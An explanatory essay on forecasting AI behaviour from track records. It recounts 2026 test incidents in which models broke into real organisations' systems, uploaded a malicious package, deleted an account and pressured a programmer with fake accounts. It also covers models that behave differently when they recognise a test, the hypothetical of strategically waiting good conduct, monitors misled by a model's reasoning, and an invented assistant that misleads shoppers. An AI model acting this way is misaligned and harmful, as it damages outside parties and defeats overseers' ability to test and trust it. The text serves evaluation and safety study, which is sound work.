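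A forecast about a promise needs both the probability that the wording will stay unchanged and the probability that the company will comply with it. If an evaluator gives the wording an 80% chance of staying unchanged for the year, and the company a 90% chance of complying if it does, the chance that the company keeps the promise as first published is 72%. She should save a dated copy of the original promise to score the forecast.

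## When past behaviour stops being a guide

A track record helps predict behaviour only while new cases resemble the old ones. In 2026 several of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests, though the company's pre-release tests had not indicated that they would do anything so serious. A record can mislead because the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, because the system or its situation has since changed, or because its good conduct was strategic. People can also make a forecast wrong by acting on it.

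### The security tests of 2026

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found a fourth in August and disclosed it in September. In each case the model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which meant breaking into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests.

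| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach the target through PyPI, the public repository for Python software | Uploaded a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring system, and stopped when it recognised a real company | Part of a replica of the internet |
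| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke its own target by mistake, and a fault in the test software stopped it from giving up | Entered an outside party's machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |

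Two of the organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A record built from victims' reports would have missed those cases.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real programmer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the programmer to approve it. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

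### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test record will look better than its conduct in use. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes signs that Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026, was even more aware of being evaluated.

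Anthropic now also uses a model's internal activity to measure its awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. That effect matters more to a forecaster than the 43% figure. A model could recognise every test and still have a reliable record if it behaved the same way whether or not it thought someone was testing it (evaluation invariance).

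The best evidence about the effect comes from AISI's follow-up to its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, gave eight models simulated security exercises based on 100 scenarios. Each exercise had a defined target that earlier attempts had failed to reach, and the researchers counted how often a model attacked somebody else instead. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

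The newer Claude models were also far more likely to say that the exercise might be testing their alignment, meaning whether they would behave as their developer intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the apparently rapid improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

Anthropic gives more of the credit to training, which XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents as a disagreement with AISI. Anthropic has some experimental support. It took a half-trained Mythos 5 and continued training it with more exercises that reward respect for limits. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Training can therefore change the score. But this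 score, too, comes from simulated audits, so the extra training may have made the model better at spotting them.

Awareness can also make a record look too bad. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may take harmful actions because it expects no real victims. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in every one of those runs its reasoning treated the environment or the people in it as fake, which was correct this time.

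Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators against discarding such runs. They cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of a model, where the work was real. Models evidently do mistake real work for a simulation, and two of Anthropic's four incidents involved that mistake.

The easiest way to check whether a model has recognised a test is to look for mentions of testing in its written reasoning, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate of recognition is probably between the two figures.

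An evaluator can then sort the trials by whether the agent recognised them as tests. Suppose the office agent completes 300 trials without hiding unfinished work, but recognises 240 of them as tests. Only the other 60 show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, so the upper bound on its breach rate is about 5% instead of 1%. The evaluator can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. Realistic material, such as replayed conversations, also helps, and UK AISI has built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

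### When the system changes

An AI system's past behaviour can fail to predict how its successor will behave, even when the same developer releases the successor a short time later. The two simulated versions of the exercise show this for four successive Claude models.

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's test | Attempt to deliver malicious code in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
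| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

A forecast of Mythos 5's conduct based on Opus 4.8 would have been much too optimistic, and one of Opus 5's based on Mythos 5 much too pessimistic. The columns also differ, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct as severe, including faking an identity, and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke the model. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 AISI runs, so it might have done worse with more time.

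The text a model reads changes as it works, even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run and inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. The real runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start would have been very far back in the text.

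A model's context also changes during long sessions, because software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in almost none of its answers just before the second summary, but in about 40% just after it. In AISI's incident, the summaries referred to real people as "personas", and the model continued from that description. Evaluators should expect a record of short sessions to be a weak guide to behaviour in long ones.

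To detect a change, she can rerun a fixed set of tasks whenever the developer updates the model or the company alters its instructions, tools or memory. The office agent broke its rule in 26% of high-pressure tasks. Suppose a new version breaks it only once in 20 such tasks. If the old rate still held, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing one breach or none, so the new version probably behaves differently. She should give the old record much less weight, perhaps treating its 50 cases as if they were five. If the count is close to what the old rate predicts, she can keep most of the record, though 20 tasks are too few to reveal a small change.

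### When the situation is new

Anthropic's first review found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both figures are correct, but the first averages over many models and tasks, most of which probably gave the model no reason to leave the exercise. A forecaster who used it for a hard task with an open internet connection would have underestimated the rate by a factor of several thousand.

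A change of setting can also improve conduct. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 tried to break out of a restricted environment in 59% of runs on coding and data work. But it never joined in when a simulation gave it a route to attack the AI company Hugging Face that other agents had partly mapped out. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in another 2026 incident. Mythos 5's rates were 82%, 59% and zero in three settings that an outsider might easily have grouped together.

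New powers are the most worrying kind of novelty, since an agent may have done no harm only because it lacked the means. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' reasoning in runs without an attack. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work, for example because they could not register an email account.

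GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, so on a simple count its record is as good as Opus 5.5's. But its successors did worse, at 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers suggest that growing ability may be part of the reason. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

An evaluator can therefore compare what an agent could do in the recorded cases with what it will be able to do next. If the record shows no harm, she should check whether the agent declined to cause harm or tried and failed. She can then remove the obstacle in a simulation and see what the agent does. If the office company wants its agent to pay invoices, it could first let the agent prepare payments for a person to approve, and start a new record with those cases. Until it has that record, its forecast for payments should be much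 less certain than its forecast for reports.

### When good conduct may be strategic

Two systems can pass every test even though one is disposed to behave well and the other behaves well only for now, because misbehaving would ruin its chance to pursue some aim of its own later. As long as no good opportunity arises, their records will be the same. The behavioral selection model implies that different motives can produce identical conduct in training, so more testing of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two systems.

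Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that a system is behaving well only until it has a real opportunity to do great harm. If both this kind of system and a safe one would pass every trial, the chance is still 2% after 10,000 clean trials. She can't safely test for this by giving the system a real opportunity, because if it has been waiting for one, it will do the harm. A simulated opportunity helps only if the system can't tell it from a real one.

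The reply is that this strategy is difficult, because the system has to tell real opportunities from tests, keep its aim out of everything it writes, and do both in every copy and every session. Evaluators can test for those abilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, covers keeping secrets, reasoning in ways outsiders can't follow, and acting carefully and decisively as relevant capabilities.

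Even slight inconsistency in a waiting system changes the result greatly. If the system would reveal itself in 1 trial in 1,000, its chance of getting through 10,000 independent trials undetected is about 0.005%, and the evaluator's 2% falls to about one in a million. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Copies with identical weights may all succeed or fail together, in which case 10,000 trials provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

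Mythos 5's contradictions under questioning give the reply some support. When it admitted that real harm was possible and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. A system that can't stay consistent across two questions seems poorly equipped to sustain a long deception. This argument will weaken as models improve, and a test of ability can mislead if the model performs below its ability.

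Other evidence can distinguish the two systems when their conduct can't. An evaluator can check what training rewarded and whether it would have favoured such an aim. The model's written reasoning can also help, provided that nobody has penalised the model for what it writes there.

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that turns this activity into short descriptions, and examined 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of them, the description indicated that the environment was real. The descriptions can include made-up content, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

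Researchers can test such methods by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking others to find it. Jordan Taylor of UK AISI wrote in May 2026, as a personal view, that investigators can usually find such goals today if the model is aware of having them. He expects finding them to become harder. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that oversight relies on were weakening.

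The reply seems strong enough that an evaluator can give some clean records weight, particularly for current models and modest stakes. Where one failure would be catastrophic, a record of good conduct is not enough on its own. Anthropic's four incidents are not examples of strategic good conduct, since the company found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

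### When people act on the forecast

Anthropic has added versions of the failed exercises to its standard pre-release tests. This will catch a repeat of the same problem, but it also makes future scores harder to interpret, because a developer can improve a bad score either by making the model more careful in general or by teaching it to handle that one exercise. The *Alignment Risk Update* discusses this risk as "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

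The results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are unusually informative on this point. Both models showed much less biased reasoning than older Claude models, and Anthropic can't have trained them to pass that particular test because it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely at the time. Results for later models won't have this advantage. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript for other researchers, and public text can end up in training data.

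Courts can choose which information reaches forecasters, and evaluators can similarly limit what developers see by keeping some test cases private. If a model does much better on the published cases than on private ones of equal difficulty, its developer has probably trained for the test. Private cases also become less useful with repeated use, because a developer that receives detailed results can work out what the cases were.

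Users also respond to forecasts, and their responses can make the forecasts wrong. Suppose the office agent hides unfinished work in 2% of reports while staff check every one, and an evaluator forecasts that this will continue. Managers may reasonably decide to stop checking. But the agent's training gave it the most reason to hide gaps in reports that nobody checks, so the rate could then rise to 10%.

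To avoid this, she can make two conditional forecasts, 2% if staff keep checking every report and 10% if they stop. She then scores only the forecast whose condition held. To know which one that is, she also needs to record every change people made after reading the forecasts.

### What each kind of evidence would have predicted

Suppose an evaluator had to forecast, before the disclosures, what Mythos 5 would do in an exercise it couldn't solve within the rules, with internet access left open by mistake.

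The record would have suggested milder trouble. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos Preview used low-level access to search for users' credentials. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) described AISI tests in which all five models cheated on security tasks and most would not admit it. From this she could have given rule-breaking a high probability. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope, so she had no cases for estimating the chance of an attack on strangers.

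Training incentives would have been a better guide. Training rewards finishing tasks, and many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. A model that assumes its surroundings are fake is therefore usually right, and the assumption can help it finish. In one training task, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card without clear permission and reasoned that this was acceptable in a sandbox. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts with this kind of excuse in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes.

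However, the excuse became less common as training went on, and milder forms of biased reasoning didn't increase, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded either consistently. An outsider also couldn't have worked out from incentives why Mythos 5 was so much worse than similar models. A decision that only Anthropic knew about may be part of the reason. It had trained two versions, one of them with early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without those exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, by no more than the usual variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. Much like OpenAI with the flattering GPT-4o, it chose a version that people liked despite a weak warning.

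Stated values would have given the worst forecast. According to Claude's constitution, the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". Someone who relied on this would have predicted restraint even from a model convinced that it was in a simulation. Asking the models would have led to a similar mistake. In 225 of 300 answers, the internal research model wrote that it wouldn't act against a target it knew to be real. In 210 of those, it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plans.

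The models' reasons still had some value once Anthropic tested them by changing the situation. Opus 4.7 justified its attack by saying that the target was part of the exercise. In replays it acted against the real company about 69% of the time, and extra evidence that the company was real made no difference. As its stated reason would suggest, a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero.

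Mythos 5's stated reason, that everything was simulated, was a much poorer guide. When the evidence that the target was real was strengthened, the share of replays in which it accepted that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but its harmful actions did not decrease. It dropped its plan only when told flatly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. In AISI's version, Järviniemi and colleagues added 16 pieces of information indicating that the programmer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 usually agreed that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every run. When its summary included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

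Anthropic had made the same error as an evaluator who trusts a model's stated reasoning. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew this view and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. It found no single root cause, but now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It considers them serious but unlikely to arise in ordinary use, and sees them as more severe cases of known problems. One of its monitoring systems had the same weakness. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50% when it had access only to the actions.

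Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has given METR access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation. The claim about ordinary use is also a forecast, and there is less evidence for it than for the other claims. In Anthropic's own simulations, several of its models tried to leave restricted environments during ordinary coding work.

Other developers have confirmed similar cases. Järviniemi and colleagues cite one at Meta, which involved an outside firm's security test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model, and one at Google, whose model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. An evaluator forecasting the next developer's model has good reason to start from these cases, since the average behaviour of other models has been an excellent predictor on tests of cheating. She can't calculate a rate from them, because companies announce the tests that went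 wrong and seldom say how many went as planned.

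## Why a forecast of conduct is not a judgment of it

Even an evaluator who had forecast the break-ins of 2026 perfectly would have needed a rule or standard to show that the models did anything wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built on this difference between predicting conduct and judging it in *The Concept of Law* (1961), which contains the best-known critique of the prediction theory.

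In an invented example, a shop accepts returns for 14 days and states this limit in its AI assistant's instructions. The developer's published rules forbid the assistant to mislead users. But training rewarded completed sales, and when customers ask about returns before buying, the assistant tells 98 in 100 of them that they have 30 days. An evaluator who gives every case a 98% chance of a false answer gets a Brier score of about 0.02, which is almost perfect, even though the assistant breaks the developer's rule nearly every time.

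### Hart's objections

Luban noted that a judge can't find out what the law requires by forecasting her own ruling. On Hart's account, when she punishes an offender, the rule is her guide and the breach is her reason for punishing. A spectator may treat the same rule as a sign that judges are likely to punish such acts, but that likelihood is irrelevant to her decision. Similarly, when a customer asks about returns, the shop's assistant will probably answer "30 days", but that probability is not a reason to give that answer. The 98% figure also doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the answer misled the customer.

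The objection Hart calls fundamental is that breaking a rule justifies a hostile reaction as well as making one likely. When a forecast fails, only the forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose the developer repairs the assistant overnight and it tells the next 100 customers the truth. An evaluator who still forecasts a 98% chance of a false answer will score 0.96, close to the worst possible, even though the assistant is no longer doing anything wrong.

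Hart also has a simpler objection, about duties that nobody will enforce. If having a duty meant being likely to suffer for neglecting it, it would be contradictory to say that a man had a duty to report for military service but had bribed the police and would never be caught. Yet people say such things and understand each other. Likewise, if the assistant misleads a tourist who never tries to return anything, its answer still breaks the rule, even though there is no chance of a complaint. Hart accepts that duty and risk usually go together, and that there would be little point in talking about legal duties if officials hardly ever enforced them.

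Hart also answers the claim that the law is whatever the highest court says it is. He compares the court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's decision is final, but it can still be wrong, because the scorer's job is to apply the scoring rule. In a different game, which he calls "scorer's discretion", the score would be whatever the scorer chose to announce, so no score could be wrong. A few bad decisions don't turn cricket into that game, but constant bad decisions that everybody accepted would.

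Developers often use another model to grade compliance, and in practice its verdict may be final. Even if the grader passes the assistant's answer about the 30 days, the assistant has still misled the customer. But if graders passed such answers for years and nobody at the developer objected, the rule against misleading customers would be written down but not in force.

Hart's broadest complaint is that the prediction theory leaves out people who accept rules. He describes an observer who watches a traffic signal and concludes that cars will probably stop when the light turns red. The observer is right, but he misses that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop. Holmes's bad man similarly uses the law as a warning of what others will do. Hart asks why less attention should go to the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what that is. The shop's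 owner may be in his position. If she wants to know what the assistant should tell customers about goods bought in a sale, a forecast of what it will tell them doesn't answer her question.

### What the internal point of view is

Hart calls the attitude of people who accept a rule the internal point of view. Readers often take the term to mean any insider's view, or how a practice looks to its participants. Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, argues that this can't be right, because Holmes's bad man is also an insider who lives under the law and takes a keen interest in it. If his outlook counted, Hart could not have complained that Holmes's theory leaves out the internal point of view.

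On Shapiro's reading, someone takes the internal point of view when she intends to follow a rule, criticises people who break it, doesn't object when others do the same, and uses words such as "ought" and "wrong" in her criticism. She doesn't have to think the rule is morally right. Hart allowed that people may accept rules out of self-interest, habit or a wish to fit in, and Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law simply to collect their pay. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz disagreed about judges, arguing that purely self-interested reasons are the wrong kind for accepting the basic rule that identifies what counts as law.

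There are several ways of not taking the internal point of view:

| Attitude to the rule | In law | With the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it (the internal point of view) | Judge who treats a breach as a reason to punish | Reviewer who marks the false answer as a fault |
| Considers it only to avoid trouble | Holmes's bad man | Shop owner who asks only whether customers will sue |
| Reports that other people accept it | Hart himself, as a theorist | Evaluator who studies how the developer's staff apply the rule |
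| Records behaviour alone | Observer who counts cars at a red light | Evaluator who counts answers of "30 days" |

Shapiro's correction applies to interviews with models. A model may describe in detail how it answers customers, but the bad man could give the same kind of insider's account, so the description is not evidence that the model accepts the rule against misleading customers.

The evaluator needs to know that other people use the rule as a standard, but she doesn't have to accept it herself, just as Hart didn't have to accept every law he described. If she only counts answers, she can report the 98% figure, but she has no grounds for calling it a failure rate.

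### Replies to Hart

In *Rethinking Legal Realism*, Leiter (1997) says that Hart's critique turned the legal realists into a philosophical joke. He thinks Hart misread them by assuming that they were analysing the concept of law, as Hart was, when they wanted to explain how judges decide cases. A theory of how judges decide may be true or false, but a judge's inability to learn the law by predicting her own decision doesn't refute it. In a later essay, *¿Qué es una teoría realista del derecho?*, Leiter argues that a realist approach leads to Hart's own view of what makes a law valid.

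Other scholars think the realists were more ambitious. Dagan (2024), in *The Real Legacy of American Legal Realism*, argues that Leiter is wrong to reduce realism to a description of how judges decide, and that he misses the realists' distinction between legal doctrine and law. Green (2005), in *Legal Realism as Theory of Law*, defends the realists' rule-scepticism as a theory of law. He reads it as an attack, like that of philosophical anarchists, on the idea that law gives people reasons to obey it.

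An evaluator can adopt Leiter's position without settling what the realists meant. She can use an assistant's track record and incentives to forecast what it will do, and Hart's objections apply only if someone treats that forecast as a judgment of its conduct, for example by calling the assistant trustworthy because its answers are predictable.

Holmes can also reply that he was advising clients, and Hart largely accepts this defence. Hart says that the prediction theory can at best describe statements of law by private people and their advisers. Where a rule is vague, he thinks a lawyer's most useful answer is often "a guarded prediction" of what the courts will do. But clients who want to obey the law need to know what it requires. A forecast helps them with a vague rule because the court's decision will settle what the rule means for them. An AI model has no such authority over its rules,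 so forecasting its answer helps much less.

In *Prediction Theories of Law and the Internal Point of View* (San Diego Law Review), Green (2014) defends prediction theories more directly, discussing a book by Laurence Claus, who revived the idea. Green rejects Claus's claim that legislators make predictions when they pass a statute. But he takes seriously the theory that a statement such as "this Act is valid law" predicts the behaviour and attitudes of people in a community. A forecast that covers attitudes can include the prediction that officials will condemn a breach, which is much of what Hart said the theory left out.

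In an earlier review, *Leiter on the Legal Realists* (2011), Green describes a prediction theory that reduces law to regularities in official behaviour, not to individual judgments. This seems to help with the problem of the scorer, since one odd ruling can then count as a departure from the pattern. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, finds the prediction theory similar to Hart's theory. When a judge calls the US Constitution law, she presupposes that other officials treat it as law, which amounts to predicting what they will say and do. One remaining difference is that Hart also requires the officials to accept the practice.

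These versions are more plausible because they predict the behaviour of officials, whose job is to apply the rules. Predicting the assistant's own behaviour can't provide a standard in the same way. The assistant falsely answers "30 days" 98% of the time, so if its usual conduct set the standard, the honest 2% of its answers would count as mistakes. A forecast that the developer's staff would condemn the false answers comes much closer to a judgment, but it fails when the staff don't understand the shop's policy or no longer care whether the assistant misleads people.

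Green thinks Hart rejected prediction theories fundamentally because Hart believed law can't exist unless officials take the internal point of view. Under a prediction theory, law can exist without that view, and the language officials use to express their acceptance of the law is morally suspect. Green's point is a useful warning for evaluators, because saying that a model "violated" a published rule can sound like a moral verdict when the rule is a company's decision. Models that explained how to perform CPR in an emergency broke the wording of OpenAI's Model Spec but gave a good answer. A forecast that a model will break a rule therefore doesn't settle what the rule means or whether it is a good one.

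### Which decisions need a standard

An insurer who covers the shop against disputes over returns needs only a forecast. If 1,000 customers a month ask about returns, the assistant misleads 980 of them. If 5% of those later win a refund that the shop would otherwise have refused, at an average of $40, the expected cost is $1,960 a month. The insurer would charge the same premium for an honest assistant that cost the shop as much by mixing up addresses.

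The shop could decide in much the same way whether to deploy the assistant, by comparing the expected cost with the profit from extra sales. It would have to decide for itself what losses it could tolerate. If it refused to deceive customers however profitable that was, it would already be using a standard. But a shop that cared only about money could make the decision without asking whether the assistant had done anything wrong.

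Such a shop ignores the difference between a fine and a tax. Both can cost the same, but Hart points out that a fine punishes people for breaking a rule they were meant to follow, whereas a tax usually leaves them free to pay and carry on. When inflation makes a fine very small, people may pay it cheerfully and stop taking the rule seriously. If the shop earns $3,000 a month from the false answers and happily pays $1,960 to settle the disputes, it is treating the settlements as a tax on misleading customers.

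Correcting the assistant requires a standard, because the forecast doesn't show which answers to change. A developer who wanted only to avoid surprises could train it to say "30 days" every time, which would make it perfectly predictable but slightly worse. Anyone who trains a model has to decide which answers to reward, and they can't determine that from how the model already behaves.

Blame depends on facts that the forecast leaves out. Suppose the shop had cut its limit from 30 days to 14 and forgotten to update the assistant's instructions. The assistant would give the same answers and the evaluator would make the same forecast, but the shop would be at fault. In the original example, much of the blame belongs to the developer, who rewarded sales without checking how the assistant made them. To divide the blame fairly, people need to know what each party should and could have done. Forecasting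 still provides some of the evidence, because a developer who had good reason to expect the false answers is more to blame than one who could not have foreseen them.

### Whether a model can accept a rule

The people in these examples can take the internal point of view. Whether the assistant can depends on what it means to accept a rule. Hart's account makes this more plausible for machines than one might expect, because acceptance doesn't require a feeling of compulsion, or even any thought about the rule at the time. As Hart notes, drivers stop at red lights and chess players move their pieces correctly without working out what the rules require.

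In his view, the behaviour surrounding the act makes this rule-following. A chess player would cite the rule if someone challenged her move or asked her beforehand what she should do, and she criticises illegal moves, including her own. A baby who happens to push a piece to the right square does none of this. In a passage that Shapiro quotes, Hart describes acceptance as a "standing disposition" to use a pattern of conduct both as a guide and as a standard for criticism.

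Some philosophers take a similar view of belief. Freedman and Toni cite Schwitzgebel (2025) for the position that a system counts as believing something if it consistently speaks and acts, or would act, as a believer does, however it is built. If the same is true of accepting a rule, the shop's assistant could count as accepting one on the basis of its conduct alone. It would have to avoid misleading customers on many subjects, correct itself when it slipped, mark down other assistants for the same fault, and treat criticism of its own answers as fair.

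Freedman and Toni's experiment supports only a weak version of this. They conclude that models have "superficial belief", meaning that a model's choices follow stable priorities that it can only partly report. But they fitted a separate behavioural model for each subject area, so their results don't show that a model's priorities in choosing drugs carry over to choosing software. A model can also have a priority without accepting it as a rule. It may consistently give safety a lot of weight, but the experiment didn't test whether it would criticise a choice that neglected safety.

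Under stricter accounts, a model's word isn't enough. Freedman and Toni describe a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) that people should attribute a belief to a model only if the belief meets conditions such as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, it should tend to be true, fit the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects and affect what the model does. A rule that a model had accepted should presumably affect its conduct too. One of the models in Anthropic's security incidents would usually fail that test, because it mostly wrote that it wouldn't act against a real target and then carried on with the task.

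Evaluators can also mistake imitation for acceptance. Language models learn from text in which people cite rules and condemn those who break them, so a model's output can sound like that of someone who accepts a rule even if the model has no tendency to follow it. Many of the signs that separate Hart's chess player from the baby are verbal, and they are weaker evidence when they come from a model. Hart saw a similar problem with judges, who might decide by hunch and then pick a rule that seemed to fit. He thought tests for such pretence could fail but didn't always. The best tests of a model are probably tests of its conduct, especially when there is no sign that anyone will check.

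Even if the assistant would be honest only because training had rewarded honesty, Shapiro's reading doesn't rule out acceptance, because people can acquire the disposition for any reason, including their pay. Raz's argument suggests a stricter requirement, at least for judges. On either view, an assistant that was honest only when it might be caught would be behaving like the bad man, however well it scored in tests.

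The dispositional answer seems the most useful one for evaluators because they can test it. Their findings so far suggest at most partial acceptance, which varies with the rule and the setting. Critics may insist that a model with all the right dispositions would still only be acting as if it accepted the rule. That difference doesn't affect a forecast as long as the dispositions are the same. It could matter for blame, since people may reasonably doubt that a system deserves blame if it doesn't understand what it has done wrong.

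### What acceptance would mean for new cases

If a model did accept its rules, evaluators could forecast its conduct in situations where it has no track record. Hart points out that people can often predict court decisions because they know that judges treat legal rules as standards, much as they can predict that chess players will move the bishop diagonally. Someone who knows that drivers accept the rules of the road can use those rules to predict what drivers will do when a police officer raises a hand, which would be hard to predict from only counting cars at a traffic light.

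Suppose the developer has repaired the shop's assistant so that it now answers questions about returns correctly. It may have come to accept the rule against misleading customers, or it may just have learned to say "14 days". The shop then starts selling warranties. The evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant accepts the rule. If it does, she expects it to mislead 2% of customers about warranties. If it has learned only the answer about returns, she expects that figure to be 40%. Her forecast is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 13%.

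If the first ten answers about warranties are all honest, she can be more than 99% confident that the assistant accepts the rule, since an assistant that misled 40% of customers would have only a 0.6% chance of giving ten honest answers in a row. Her forecast for another new subject, such as delivery dates, falls to about 2%. This assumes there are only two possibilities. An assistant might also be honest only where customers can easily check, so she should include some questions whose answers nobody is likely to check.

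Even full acceptance of a rule would leave some cases open. Hart's example is a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly bans cars but may or may not ban an electric toy car. If the rule's makers never considered toys, somebody has to choose. The shop's assistant would face a similar choice if a customer asked whether a warranty covered accidental damage and the full answer ran to two pages. It would have to leave something out, and the evaluator couldn't predict what from its acceptance of the rule. She would have to forecast that from how it had shortened other answers.

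A breach doesn't prove that a model has rejected a rule, either. Hart imagines someone who breaks a promise to visit a friend because another person is dangerously ill. The promise-breaker still accepts that people should keep their promises and can explain why this case is an exception. So when the assistant misleads a customer, the evaluator can point out the false answer and see what the assistant does next. If it admits the fault but gives the same false answer later in the conversation, she should base her forecast on its record rather than on the rule.
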